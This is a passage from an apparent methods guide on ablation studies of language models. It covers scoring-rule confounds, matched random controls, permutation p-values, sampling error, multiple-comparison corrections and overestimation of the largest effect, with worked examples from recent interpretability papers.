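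Removing those five heads lowered GSM8K by 40.6 points on average, but lowered the average of four general benchmarks by only 1.0. The model has to write an answer on GSM8K but only choose one on the general benchmarks, so the heads could in principle have been for writing. But removing them also lowered accuracy on simple sums by 60.2 points, and Bair and colleagues scored the sums by likelihood, which doesn't require the model to write an answer. Nikankin and colleagues had already identified two of the heads in 2024, by a different method, as attending to the first and second numbers in a sum, which makes this about as good as evidence from benchmark losses gets.

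Other heads appeared repeatedly, regardless of the task. One was L1H29 (head 29 in layer 1, counting from 0). Without it, the model gave an extremely low likelihood to every answer option on several multiple-choice benchmarks. On GSM8K it often repeated one sentence of its reasoning, and on MBPP it always wrote the same function to check whether a number is prime. The last column below gives the share of the above-chance score that the model lost.

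| Benchmark | Intact | Without L1H29 | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sums | 85.3% | 0.0% | 85.3 | 100% |
| GSM8K | 78.5% | 1.2% | 77.3 | 98% |
| HellaSwag (4 options) | 79.3% | 30.0% | 49.3 | 91% |
| MMLU (4 options) | 68.0% | 23.2% | 44.8 | 100% |
| ARC-Challenge (4 options) | 55.2% | 22.8% | 32.4 | 100% |
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 84.1% | 58.9% | 25.2 | 74% |

The two mathematics tests lost the most points, which suggests a mathematics head. But measured as a share of each test's original score, the losses were severe on almost every test. The exceptions were a test that counts the swear words a model produces on request and one that asks for rhymes. A model that had started repeating itself could still produce as many swear words, so the swearing result doesn't show that the model's language was intact.

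If removing a part makes every answer option very unlikely but the correct one is still the most likely of them, accuracy does not change. Researchers who score by likelihood should therefore record the total probability of the options as well as which option is most likely.

Another pair of heads shows how much a result can depend on the scoring rule. The table gives the score changes, in percentage points, when Bair and colleagues removed one head from each of two Llama models. WMDP is a test of hazardous knowledge.

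| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B without L1H31 | Llama 3.2 3B without L0H14 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −0.2 | −36.7 |
| WMDP, biology | +0.1 | −41.1 |
| WMDP, chemistry | −0.4 | −20.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | −32.8 | +0.4 |
| HellaSwag | −47.8 | −1.5 |
| GSM8K | −77.2 | −1.3 |

Bair and colleagues describe L0H14 as a head for knowledge-based multiple choice, but removing it did not lower the score on ARC-Challenge, which consists of multiple-choice questions about school science. The scoring method is a more likely explanation. The standard versions of MMLU and WMDP compare the probabilities of the letters A to D, while those of ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag compare the probabilities of the full text of each answer. L0H14 seems to matter for picking a letter, and L1H31 for producing or judging running text. Testing the 3B model only on MMLU would have made L0H14 look like a knowledge head.

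### Choosing the tests

Suppose researchers suspect that a layer does arithmetic. Four small tests separate this from the most likely alternatives.

| Test | If the layer does arithmetic | If it helps to write answers | If the model breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums, four options | Falls | Holds | Falls |
| Sums, written answer | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Trivia, four options | Holds | Holds | Falls |
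| Trivia, written answer | Holds | Falls | Falls |

The sums and the trivia questions should have the same layout, instructions and number of worked examples, and their answers should be of similar length. The researchers can match the difficulty by adding digits to the sums or choosing more obscure facts until the intact model scores about the same on both. For the four-option tests, they should score both the letters and the full text of the answers. They also need enough questions to tell a real loss from luck, which they can judge from the standard errors.

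One kind of arithmetic test isn't enough. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing the heads that Bair and colleagues found using GSM8K lowered the GSM8K score from 32.9% to 10.1%, but lowered the score on simple sums only from 51.7% to 49.7%. Those heads evidently contribute something that only the word problems need. In the 8B model, removing the corresponding heads lowered both scores. When two tests of a supposed function disagree, as they did in the 1B model, researchers should describe the loss more narrowly instead of averaging the results.

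The outputs are worth recording along with the scores. Useful figures are the share of responses with a recognisable answer, the share that reach the token limit, and the share that repeat themselves. Song and Zheng count a response as repetitive if any sequence of eight tokens occurs at least three times. By that measure, 30.2% of completed responses from the intact GLM-4.7-Flash were repetitive, compared with 41.5% after they removed 19% of its layers. These shares are therefore hard to interpret without the intact model's figures.

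Researchers also need to read a sample of the model's answers. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a pruned model can reach the right answer through degraded reasoning, or reason soundly and then fail when the scoring program extracts the answer. Kim and colleagues give an example from GSM8K, which asks how many minutes a woman walks in five days if she works eight hours a day and walks for five minutes in each hour. The intact model answered 200. A model with some MLP weights deleted answered 12,000, because it multiplied the five minutes by the 480 minutes in her working day instead of by eight hours. A model that had also lost attention weights fell into an endless loop of multiplying and dividing. Both damaged models score zero on this question, but the one that answered 12,000 wrote fluently and did every multiplication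 correctly.

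## Comparing targeted damage with random damage

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, switched off 126 randomly chosen neurons in Qwen3-8B, about one in every 10,000. The model's score on the mathematics test MATH-500 fell from 94.2% to 63.8%, while its MMLU score rose slightly, from 82.1% to 82.4%. Performance on MATH-500 is probably easy to damage, since random removal also lowered it much more than performance on MMLU in several other models. A similar pattern after removing deliberately selected neurons would therefore not, by itself, show that those neurons specialise in mathematics.

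In a matched random control, researchers ablate many random sets of parts that resemble the targeted set and measure how often the score falls as much as it did for the targeted set. If the targeted set doesn't have a larger effect than the random sets, they have no reason to single it out, even if the score fell a lot.

### Building the control

The random sets should match the targeted set in every property that affects the amount of damage, except the property the claim is about.

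| Property | What a larger loss might mean if the sets differ in it |
|---|---|
| Number of parts | The researchers removed more of the network |
| Depth | More of the later layers depend on the targeted parts |
| Type | Parts of this kind, such as whole layers, always matter more |
| Activation size | The targeted parts add larger numbers to the residual stream, so removing them disturbs it more |

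A study of whether attention layers matter more than other layers has to vary the type of layer removed and match the removed layers in all other respects.

1. Fix the targeted parts and the quantity to compare before running the control.
2. Draw random sets with the same number of parts at each depth, of the same type and with similar average activation.
3. Ablate every set in the same way as the target and test it on the same questions.
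4. Report the whole distribution of results, including how many random sets did at least as much damage as the target.

A claim of selectivity rests on the difference between the losses on two benchmarks, so that difference should be compared for targeted and random sets. Removing the random neurons from Qwen3-8B lowered its MATH-500 score by 30.4 points and raised its MMLU score by 0.3, a difference of 30.7 points between the losses. A targeted set with a difference of 25 points would look highly selective on its own, even though the random set's difference was larger.

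The count in the last step gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the target were no different from a random set. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, uses a formula from the statisticians Phipson and Smyth:

*p* = (*n* + 1) / (*N* + 1),

where *N* is the number of random sets and *n* is the number that did at least as much damage as the target. The added ones count the target itself. If it is no different from the others, it is equally likely to take any of the *N* + 1 places in the ranking, so it comes top with probability 1/(*N* + 1). No result can have a smaller p-value than that.

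| Random sets | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.17 |
| 19 | 0.05 |
| 99 | 0.01 |
| 320 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 0.002 |

With three random sets, the p-value cannot fall below 0.25, even if removing the target destroys the model and removing the random sets has no effect. Most people would still find such a gap persuasive, but only because they assume that a fourth random set would behave like the first three, which is often false.

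Close matching can also limit how low the p-value can go. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 attention heads in each layer, so a single head has only 31 alternatives at the same depth. Even if researchers test all 31, the p-value cannot be lower than 1/32, or about 0.03. To get below that, they have to include heads from neighbouring layers and match depth less exactly.

### Removing layers from two hybrid models

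Some language models combine ordinary attention with mechanisms that take less computation on long texts. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) tested whether two small models of this kind use both components. One of them, Qwen3.5-0.8B, has 18 layers that use linear attention, which takes less computation, and six that use ordinary attention. They skipped all the layers of one kind, then skipped the same number of randomly chosen layers. Skipping a layer also removes its MLP block, but the random sets control for this because they lose the same number of MLP blocks.

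| Layers removed | Mean accuracy, targeted | Mean accuracy, random (3 draws) | Perplexity, targeted | Mean perplexity, random (5 draws) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | – | 7.6 | – |
| 18 linear-attention | 20.2% | 19.9% (SD 1.1) | 268,337 | 1,748,920 (SD 766,270) |
| 6 ordinary attention | 21.0% | 20.6% (SD 0.5) | 625 | 41,154 (SD 81,609) |

Accuracy is the average over five benchmarks, and SD is the standard deviation. Accuracy was about the same whichever layers were removed, but every ablation had lowered it to roughly 20%, the average a model would get by guessing. A floor effect at that level would hide any difference between the kinds of layer. Removing one or two layers at a time would have been a more sensitive test.

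Perplexity has no such floor, and here the targeted sets seem to do much less damage than the random ones. Borobia and colleagues calculate ratios of 6.5 for the linear-attention layers and 66 for the attention layers. The second ratio depends on one of the five random sets, which happened to include layer 0, a linear-attention layer, and gave a perplexity of 204,370. The other four averaged 350, so removing the attention layers, which gave 625, did more damage than those four did on average.

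A random set of six of the 24 layers has a one in four chance of including layer 0, so all five random sets would miss it in 24% of experiments. Their mean perplexity would then have been about 350, below the targeted set's 625, and the conclusion would have been reversed. Averaging the prediction errors instead of the perplexities reduces the outlier's influence. The random average then corresponds to a perplexity of at most about 1,250, which is twice the targeted figure rather than 66 times. Ranks are even less sensitive to the outlier. The other four random sets averaged 350, so at most two of them can have exceeded 625. Counting the outlier, between one and three of the five random sets did more damage than the targeted set, so the attention layers don't stand out in the ranking.

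The ratio for the 18 linear-attention layers is steadier but means less, because both of the models it compares are severely damaged. A current model that guessed evenly among all the tokens in its vocabulary would have a perplexity of at most a few hundred thousand. At 268,337, the model has therefore lost practically all its ability to predict text, and at 1,748,920 it confidently predicts wrong tokens.

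Borobia and colleagues also removed random layers from Qwen2.5-0.5B, an ordinary transformer with 24 layers. Removing six layers multiplied its perplexity by about 641,000 on average, compared with about 5,400 for the hybrid. They suggest that the hybrid tolerates structural damage better. They may be right, but the hybrid's average again comes almost entirely from the draw that included layer 0, and would be about 46 without it. Because one draw can change a mean by a factor of 100, these means are a weak basis for comparing the two architectures.

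The second hybrid, Falcon-H1-0.5B, provides a better comparison because each of its 36 blocks has an attention path and a Mamba-2 path side by side. The two types are equal in number and at the same depths, so each is a control for the other. Removing all the Mamba-2 paths raised perplexity from 5.6 to 295, while removing all the attention paths raised it only to 17.7. In Qwen, the two kinds of layer differ in number and only one kind includes layer 0, so we can infer little about the kinds themselves from the gap between 268,337 and 625.

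Falcon's accuracy also depends on which component is removed, provided the damage is small enough for a difference to show. Removing attention from the middle third of the blocks lowered GSM8K from 40% to 0, while removing Mamba-2 from the same blocks lowered it to 28%. MMLU fell by almost the same amount in both cases, to 44.1% without attention and 45.4% without Mamba-2. The GSM8K scores come from only 50 questions, but this is the kind of result needed to support a claim that mathematics depends particularly on middle-layer attention.

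Borobia and colleagues warn that the six-layer control varies too much to interpret firmly. They limit their claim that linear attention and Mamba-2 are dominant for predicting text to the interventions they tested, and they offer their results as hypotheses to check in larger models. They also advise against comparing the size of losses between Qwen and Falcon, because silencing a Falcon path leaves the block's MLP in place.

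### Matching for activation size

Ji and colleagues ran random controls as part of a search for "keystone neurons", a very small set of neurons that everything a model does depends on. They count each row or column of a weight matrix in the attention and MLP blocks as a neuron. They gave the model four prompts, on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and a multilingual task, and recorded every neuron's average absolute activation. They chose as candidates the neurons that ranked near the top of their own matrix on all four prompts, then switched off more and more of the top candidates until the model collapsed.

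Removing 90 neurons, or 0.0072% of the total, brought all four benchmark scores to zero in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Ji and colleagues tested several alternative explanations.

| Control in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Result | Explanation tested |
|---|---|---|
| 90 random neurons | MMLU 70.6% (intact 71.3%) | Any 90 neurons would do |
| 90 random neurons from one type of matrix, for each of six types | No score fell by more than 5 points | Some types of matrix are fragile |
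| 90 neurons with large weights | MMLU 67.6%, MATH-500 29.5% (intact 49.6%) | Large weights cause the damage |
| Each keystone neuron replaced by a random one from the same layer and matrix | All scores zero | Setting neurons to zero causes the damage |

These controls are stronger than those in most ablation studies. The large-weight control is the most informative because removing large-weight neurons also lowered scores. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it cut MMLU from 75.7% to 45.2% and MATH-500 from 74.8% to 10.8%. If the only control had been ordinary random neurons, readers would have attributed all of that damage to whatever is special about keystone neurons.

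None of these controls matches activation size, even though Ji and colleagues selected the neurons for their high activation. If a keystone neuron typically outputs 100 and an ordinary one outputs 1, removing 90 keystone neurons takes away 100 times as much activation as removing 90 ordinary ones. The replacement test doesn't solve this problem, because it puts an ordinary neuron's output where later computations normally receive a very large one. The researchers also held the keystone neurons at their average values, and the model still collapsed, but this test doesn't solve the problem either. They found that these neurons vary little relative to their averages, but a 5% variation around 100 is still five times as large as a 100% variation around 1.

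Jiang shows how to build the missing control, though for directions in the residual stream rather than single neurons. He drew 10,000 random directions, measured how much the model's activations varied along each, and kept the 200 whose variation was closest to the targeted direction's. In all four comparisons he reports, removing the targeted direction did more damage than removing any of the 200, giving a p-value of about 0.005. Ji and colleagues could build a similar control from neurons that are highly active on one prompt but not on all four. If no other neurons are as active as the keystone neurons, a matched control is impossible, and the experiment shows only that removing the largest signals breaks the model.

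Random damage can also be matched to targeted damage by its effect instead of by the number of neurons removed. Ji and colleagues removed larger and larger random sets from the Llama model. Removing 71,936 random neurons brought perplexity on one collection of web text to 447, close to the 522 reached by removing the 90 keystone neurons. With the random neurons gone, the MMLU score was 18.6%, below guessing, and the other three scores were at or near zero. Similar disruption therefore produced nearly the same pattern of losses. The keystone neurons stand out because removing only 90 of them has the effect of removing about 72,000 others, not because the model fails in a special way without them.

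The word "collapse" can also be misleading. In Qwen3-8B, removing the keystone neurons reduced all four scores to zero, but perplexity on the same web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, while removing random neurons raised it to 17.2. The model could still predict text fairly well. Its score of zero on MMLU is well below what guessing would achieve, which suggests that it had stopped giving recognisable answers.

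### When a few random sets do enormous damage

In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) used hundreds of random sets of neurons and found that their results spread very unevenly. He was looking for neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B that respond to particular elements of Python, such as the `for` loop. He compared each neuron's activation at the word "for" in real loops with its activation at the same word elsewhere, for example in comments, and divided the difference by the usual spread of its activation on ordinary code. The 5% of neurons with the largest values, 7,373 out of 147,456, made up the carrier set for `for`.

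Wilam then zeroed each set of carriers and measured the rise in prediction error at places where Python's grammar fixes the next token. Sixteen elements had suitable places. At the end of training, removing the carriers raised the error by a median of 0.40 nats more than removing an equal number of random neurons. (An extra 0.40 nats makes perplexity about 1.5 times as high.) For `try`, the difference was 5.95 nats.

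Standard deviations of the random results are a poor unit for these differences, because a targeted set could do more damage than 99% of random sets and still lie within one standard deviation of their average. A few random sets happened to include neurons that the model could not do without, and the standard deviation kept growing as Wilam drew more sets. The same thing happened on a small scale in Qwen3.5-0.8B, where the standard deviation of the six-layer control was twice its mean.

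Wilam ranked the damage from removing each element's carrier set against the damage from removing each of 320 random sets. After 4 billion tokens of training, 2 of the 16 carrier sets did more damage than every random set. The number rose to 8 after 84 billion tokens and was still 8 after 2 trillion. With 320 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/321 (0.003115), just below the 0.05/16 (0.003125) needed to pass the usual 0.05 threshold after correcting for 16 tests. With 100 random sets, no element could have passed, however much damage its carrier set did.

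For those eight elements, the control is good evidence that removing an arbitrary 5% of neurons does not usually do the same harm. It doesn't show whether removing another 5% of busy neurons, those that carry many elements, would. Wilam matched the random sets only for number of neurons, and the carriers of `for` are concentrated among the busy ones. He also tried choosing carriers more simply, using a single measure of each neuron's spread across all positions in the code. Removing those carriers did 0.73 nats more damage than the random average, compared with 0.40 for the original carriers. He thinks the gap is larger because removing neurons with larger activations does more damage.

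The other carrier sets would make a stricter control. Wilam found carriers for 169 elements, with the same number of neurons in each set, so one could remove the carriers of the other 168 in turn and measure the error at `for` loops. If removing the carriers of `for` caused the largest error, the p-value would be 1/169, or 0.006, which would be evidence that they matter particularly to loops. Closely related elements share some carriers, so it would be sensible to report the result with and without those elements.

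### Passing the control without removing the information

Removing a targeted direction can reduce accuracy far more than removing random ones, even when the model still has the information that the researchers meant to remove. Jiang trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a quantity from a layer's vectors, on a task that involves tracking how deeply brackets are nested. He then removed the direction that the probe had used. When he did this at layer 7 of Pythia-160M, the model lost 30.2% of its above-chance accuracy on the task, compared with 0.4% when he removed random directions.

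This result does not prove that the model needs the information the probe had read. The random control ruled out general disruption as the cause of the loss, but the ablation had not removed that information. When Jiang trained new probes on the altered vectors of his small models, they were as accurate as the old ones. In one transformer, the original probe had read nesting depth with 100% accuracy before the removal, and a new probe did the same afterwards, because the information was also available along other directions.

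Jiang removed directions one at a time, training a new probe after each removal, until the probe did no better than guessing or he reached a fixed limit. He compared each result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. In a small transformer trained on brackets, removing 32 of the probe's directions eliminated 82.9% of the above-chance accuracy, while removing 32 random directions eliminated 3.8%. Even after he reached his limit of 100 directions, probes could still detect some information about bracket depth, so the removal was incomplete.

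A small loss also needs a control. Removing the probe's direction from Mamba-130M on the odd-or-even task caused a loss of 0.02%, but the activations varied no more along this direction than along a random one, so there was little to remove. The small loss is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the direction. When Jiang removed about 255 directions, the model lost 88.6% of its above-chance accuracy, compared with 1.3% for random directions. He considers a single-direction result uninterpretable if the direction carries less than three times the variance of a random one.

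A random control inside one layer cannot show whether the researchers chose the right layer. Jiang wanted to use the layer where the probe was most accurate, but on brackets several consecutive layers reached 100%. In a four-layer Mamba model, two random seeds selected layer 2, where removing the probe's direction lowered the score by 12 to 14%, and two selected layer 3, where removing it had no effect. Averaging over the seeds would have made the difference look like variation between models, when much of it came from how the computer broke the tie. Jiang now uses the earliest layer whose probe accuracy is within half a point of the best, and reports results for every layer when he can.

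### When a random set is an unfair comparison

Random sets are poor controls when they make up most of the network. Two sets of *m* parts from a network of *M* parts share at least 2*m* − *M* of them. Any random set of 18 of Qwen3.5-0.8B's 24 layers therefore includes at least 12 of the 18 linear-attention layers, so the control mostly repeats the targeted ablation. Jiang found the same problem in his bracket models, whose vectors have 128 entries. The transformer lost 58.6% of its above-chance accuracy when he removed 100 random directions and 93.2% when he removed 100 of the probe's directions. This difference was much smaller than with 32 directions, and he concludes that the comparison on this task should use 32.

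A vital part like layer 0 makes the control unfair in the other direction if the target could never have included it, because random sets that do include it make the target look harmless. It is better to build this restriction into the sampling than to drop those sets after seeing the results, since one could always find a reason to drop an inconvenient draw. Qwen3.5-0.8B has three linear-attention layers for every attention layer, so if they come in groups of four, researchers could remove one linear-attention layer from each of the six groups. That gives 3⁶ = 729 possible control sets, all spread through the network like the attention layers. A third of them would contain layer 0, and the researchers could decide in advance to report those separately.

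The comparison is also uneven if researchers searched for the targeted set but chose the random sets without searching. Ji and colleagues enlarged their set until the model failed, then compared it with random sets of that final size. A search like this finds something damaging more often than a single random draw does, so the fair control is to repeat the search, for example by ranking the neurons in random order and enlarging that set until the model fails. Their experiment with larger random sets comes close to this. All four scores reached zero only after they removed 144,064 neurons, about 1,600 times as many as in the keystone set, and that gap is far too large for the search to explain.

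## Sampling error and the search for the best result

When Borobia and colleagues removed the Mamba-2 paths from the middle third of Falcon-H1-0.5B's blocks, the model's GSM8K score fell from 40% to 28%. They tested it on 50 questions, so the number of correct answers fell from 20 to 14. A different set of 50 questions might have shown no drop or one twice as large.

### The error in a single score

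If a model answers *n* questions and gets a share *p* of them right, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The standard error of a benchmark score is the typical distance between the measured score and the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. It is 6.9 percentage points for a score of 40% on 50 questions, and 1.1 points for a score of 50% on 2,000 questions. The long-run score lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one about 95% of the time, so 40% on 50 questions is compatible with a long-run score anywhere from 26% to 54%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

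Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger, unwritten set of questions. This suits ablation studies, because a claim that a layer does arithmetic is about arithmetic in general, not 50 particular sums.

The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). For Falcon's scores of 40% and 28%, it is 9.4 points. The 12-point drop is 1.3 times that, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five. Removing the attention paths from the same blocks took the score from 40% to 0, which is far too large a drop to attribute to chance, even with 50 questions.

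### Comparing the answers question by question

The formula for independent scores leaves out useful information here, because the intact and ablated networks answer the same questions and mostly get the same ones wrong. The two hypothetical ablations below both lower a score from 65% to 58% on 200 questions.

| | Ablation A | Ablation B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 110 | 70 |
| Right before, wrong after | 20 | 60 |
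| Wrong before, right after | 6 | 46 |
| Wrong before and after | 64 | 24 |
| Standard error of the 7-point loss | 2.5 points | 5.1 points |
| p-value (McNemar's test) | 0.009 | 0.21 |

McNemar's test uses only the questions whose result changed. If the ablation had no effect on accuracy, each change would be equally likely to be from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 6 would then occur only 0.9% of the time, but one at least as uneven as 60 to 46 would occur about 21% of the time. Treating the scores before and after ablation as independent would give a standard error of 4.9 points for both ablations, and neither loss would be convincing.

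The standard errors in the table come from

SE = √((*D* − *δ*²) / *n*),

where *D* is the share of questions whose result changed in either direction and *δ* is the net change in the score. *D* is worth reporting for its own sake. Ablation B changed the result on more than half the questions, so it disturbed the model far more than ablation A did, although its effect on the score is less certain.

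Some quantities, such as the relevance score of Hinostroza and colleagues, which is a ratio, have no simple formula for their sampling error. Researchers can estimate it with the bootstrap. They draw 200 questions at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and keep each question's intact and ablated answers together. They recalculate the quantity, repeat the process several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

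Claiming that a part matters more for one task than another requires the standard error of the difference between the two losses. Suppose removing a part lowers the arithmetic score by 7 points and the trivia score by 4, each with a standard error of 2.5. The losses differ by 3 points, and the standard error of that difference is 3.5 if the errors are independent. This result does not show that the part matters more for arithmetic, even though only the arithmetic loss is significant at the 5% level.

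Many papers report only accuracies, but readers can still roughly estimate the paired standard error of the difference between two models with similar scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that this error is usually close to the standard error of one model's score.

### Related questions, random answers and prompts

All these formulas assume that the questions are independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get every question about it wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error of one model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so DROP gave about as much information as 1,000 independent questions. Ablation researchers create the same problem when they generate hundreds of questions from a few templates. They can correct for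 it by treating each passage or template as one unit, for example by resampling whole groups in the bootstrap.

Most models choose their tokens with some randomness, which is a second source of error. Researchers can reduce it by collecting several answers to each question and averaging their scores. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to certain, two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. For HumanEval, which has 164 questions, Wang calculates that two models must differ by 11 points to be significantly different at the 5% level in a test that treats their scores as independent. A paired test lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging several answers per question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

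Miller advises against removing sampling randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick its most probable token. A model that would get a true-or-false question right 60% of the time then always gets it right, and one that would get it right 40% of the time never does. In his example, this triples the variance that comes from the choice of questions. If the model doesn't need to write out its reasoning, it is better to record the probability it gives to the correct answer, which removes the randomness without increasing that variance.

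Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, give evidence that such continuous scores are more sensitive. They divided the spread of scores among comparable models by how much one model's score fluctuated near the end of training. When they replaced accuracy with a measure of how probable the correct answer was, this ratio rose from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP. Their models had only a billion parameters and could hardly do these tasks, so the advantage is probably smaller for capable models. A probability score also measures something different from accuracy, and removing a layer needed only for writing answers may not change it.

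Adding benchmark questions does not reduce the error that comes from the choice of prompt. Suppose the loss from an ablation has a standard error of 2.5 points from sampling questions, and also varies between reasonable prompts with a standard deviation of 3 points. The total standard error is √(2.5² + 3²) = 3.9 points with one prompt and √(2.5² + 3²/5) = 2.8 points when the loss is averaged over five.

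### Hundreds of comparisons

Suppose researchers test 84 ablations on five benchmarks and compare each result with the intact model's. That makes 420 comparisons, and about 21 of them would be significant at the 5% level even if no ablation had any effect. These false positives may also cluster, because all 84 comparisons on a benchmark use the same answers from the intact model. If the intact model scored unusually high by chance, many ablations will look harmful.

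Three corrections are common. Bonferroni's divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, here giving 0.05/420, or 0.00012, which requires an effect of about 3.85 standard errors. It keeps the chance of even one false result below 5%. Holm's gives the same guarantee but is slightly more lenient. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/420, the next smallest with 0.05/419 and so on, stopping at the first failure. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure compares the *k*th smallest p-value with *k* × 0.05/420, finds the largest *k* that passes, and accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values. On average, at most 5% of the results it accepts are false, if the comparisons are independent or positively related in certain ways.

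These are the four smallest p-values from an imaginary study with 420 comparisons. All the others are too large to pass under any method.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00004 | 0.00012 | 0.00012 | 0.00012 |
| 2 | 0.00030 | 0.00012 | 0.00012 | 0.00024 |
| 3 | 0.00034 | 0.00012 | 0.00012 | 0.00036 |
| 4 | 0.00200 | 0.00012 | 0.00012 | 0.00048 |

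Only the top result is significant under Bonferroni and Holm. The top three are significant under Benjamini–Hochberg, which includes the second result even though its p-value is above its own limit, because the third result's p-value is below its limit. Benjamini–Hochberg works well for choosing candidates for further tests. A researcher who plans to publish the claim "layer 14 is needed for mathematics" should use Holm, because one false result would make that claim wrong.

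The count has to include every comparison the researchers looked at, including prompts and scoring rules that they tried and dropped. It is cheaper to name a few comparisons before the study, because a researcher who tests only three of them needs a threshold of 0.017 and not 0.00012. (A control made of random parts needs thousands of random sets to reach the stricter threshold.)

### Why the largest effect is an overestimate

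Corrections for multiple comparisons address whether an effect exists, but picking the largest measured effect also exaggerates its size. Suppose that none of the 84 ablations does anything and that each measured change has a standard error of 7 points, roughly what 50 questions give. The largest of 84 independent random errors is about 2.4 standard errors on average, so the best ablation would appear to raise the score by about 17 points.

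When some effects are real, the largest measured one is usually an effect that was both large and lucky. If the true effects follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation *τ*, and the measurements have standard error *σ*, the best estimate of the true effect behind a measured effect *x* is

*x* × *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²).

Suppose the measured gain is 12 points and the true effects vary across layers with a standard deviation *τ* of 3 points. The best estimate of the true gain is then 1.9 points with 50 questions, where the standard error *σ* is 7 points, and 10.6 points with 2,000 questions, where *σ* is 1.1. The formula shrinks extreme effects too much if a few layers matter far more than the rest, as layer 16 of OLMo does.

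Strict thresholds make overestimation worse, because a modest effect can pass only if sampling error has inflated it. The reliable fix is to select the largest effect using one set of questions and measure it again using another.

### Ng's duplication maps

In *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (2026), David Noel Ng, who publishes as dnhkng, reverses the reasoning of an ablation study. He made a model run some of its layers twice and looked for blocks that raised its scores when repeated. He takes such a block to be a unit that carries out a complete operation. To repeat layers 24 to 34, for example, the model runs layers 0 to 34, then layer 24 to the end, with its weights unchanged.

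Ng applied this to Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers and therefore 2,080 possible blocks. He scored each arrangement on 16 mathematics questions and 16 scenarios from EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence. He also repeated single layers up to eight times and searched 3,024 combinations of blocks. Then he trained a statistical model on 4,411 of his results, used it to rank two million more arrangements, and measured the 100 most promising.

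Because 16 questions were too few for final claims, he retested about 100 leading arrangements from each search, 397 in all, on 120 mathematics questions and 139 scenarios. Four of them made up the final frontier, meaning that no other arrangement scored better with fewer extra layers. The table below compares these four with two winners of the block search.

| Layers repeated | Items used | Mathematics gain | Emotional-intelligence gain |
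|---|---|---|---|
| 24–34 | 16 + 16 | 0.1203 | 0.0900 |
| 29–33 | 16 + 16 | 0.0644 | 0.0975 |
| 33 | 120 + 139 | 0.0179 | 0.0945 |
| 31–33 | 120 + 139 | 0.0207 | 0.0972 |
| 30–34 | 120 + 139 | 0.0279 | 0.0979 |
| 26–33 | 120 + 139 | 0.0279 | 0.1009 |

A search like this would be expected to find a mathematics gain of 0.1203 by luck. The intact model averaged 0.8763 on the 16 questions in the single-layer search, which gives a standard error of about 0.08, so the best of 2,080 blocks scored only about 1.5 standard errors above the intact model. On 120 questions, the same average would give a standard error of about 0.03, which is larger than the gains of 0.018 to 0.028. Ng's scores allow partial credit, which reduces these standard errors, but the surviving mathematics gains could still be zero.

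The decline from 0.12 to about 0.02 could have causes other than luck. The rows describe different arrangements, and the questions also changed. The original 16 were mostly cube roots, while half of the 120 are square roots and a quarter are multiplications. If the intact model scores higher on the new mixture, its score has less room to improve. On the original questions, a gain of 0.1203 would already have raised its score to 0.997.

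Ng does not list both scores for any arrangement, but his tables allow two comparisons. The block 24–34 had the highest combined gain in the block search, 0.2104, so it should have been among the 100 blocks he measured again. It did not reach the frontier, although any arrangement with a combined gain above 0.1288 would have done so. Its gain must therefore have fallen by more than a third, as one expects when the highest of many noisy scores is measured again. Repeating layer 33 once raised the emotional-intelligence score by 0.0945 on the 139 scenarios, although no repetition of a single layer had raised it by more than 0.0131 on the 16 scenarios. Overestimation cannot explain an increase, so the 16 scenarios were evidently a poor guide to the 139, whether because of their content, their small number or some difference in how Ng ran the model.

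The emotional-intelligence gains are probably real. The largest of 397 independent random errors is about three standard errors, so luck could produce a gain of 0.0945 only if the standard error were about 0.03. The gain would then have to vary between scenarios with a standard deviation of about 0.37, which is very large on a test where the intact model scores about 0.74. This conclusion is possible only because there was a second set of questions. A stricter study would have measured the final four on a third set, since Ng used the second to choose them from 397.

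The model that ranked two million arrangements had no such protection. Its rankings correlated at 0.93 with measured combined gains that Ng had kept out of its training, but those gains were measured on the same 16 questions and 16 scenarios as the training data. The model was therefore trained to predict scores on those 32 items, including whatever was peculiar to them.

### Do the gains reveal circuits?

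Ng concludes that reasoning in transformers "is organised into discrete functional circuits". In *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*, about his earlier work on Qwen2-72B, he gave a clear reason for thinking so. Repeating a single layer did nothing, and only blocks of about seven layers helped, as if the block had to run as a whole. (He had not used the leaderboard's benchmarks in his search, so that model's first place was a fair test of whether duplication helps.)

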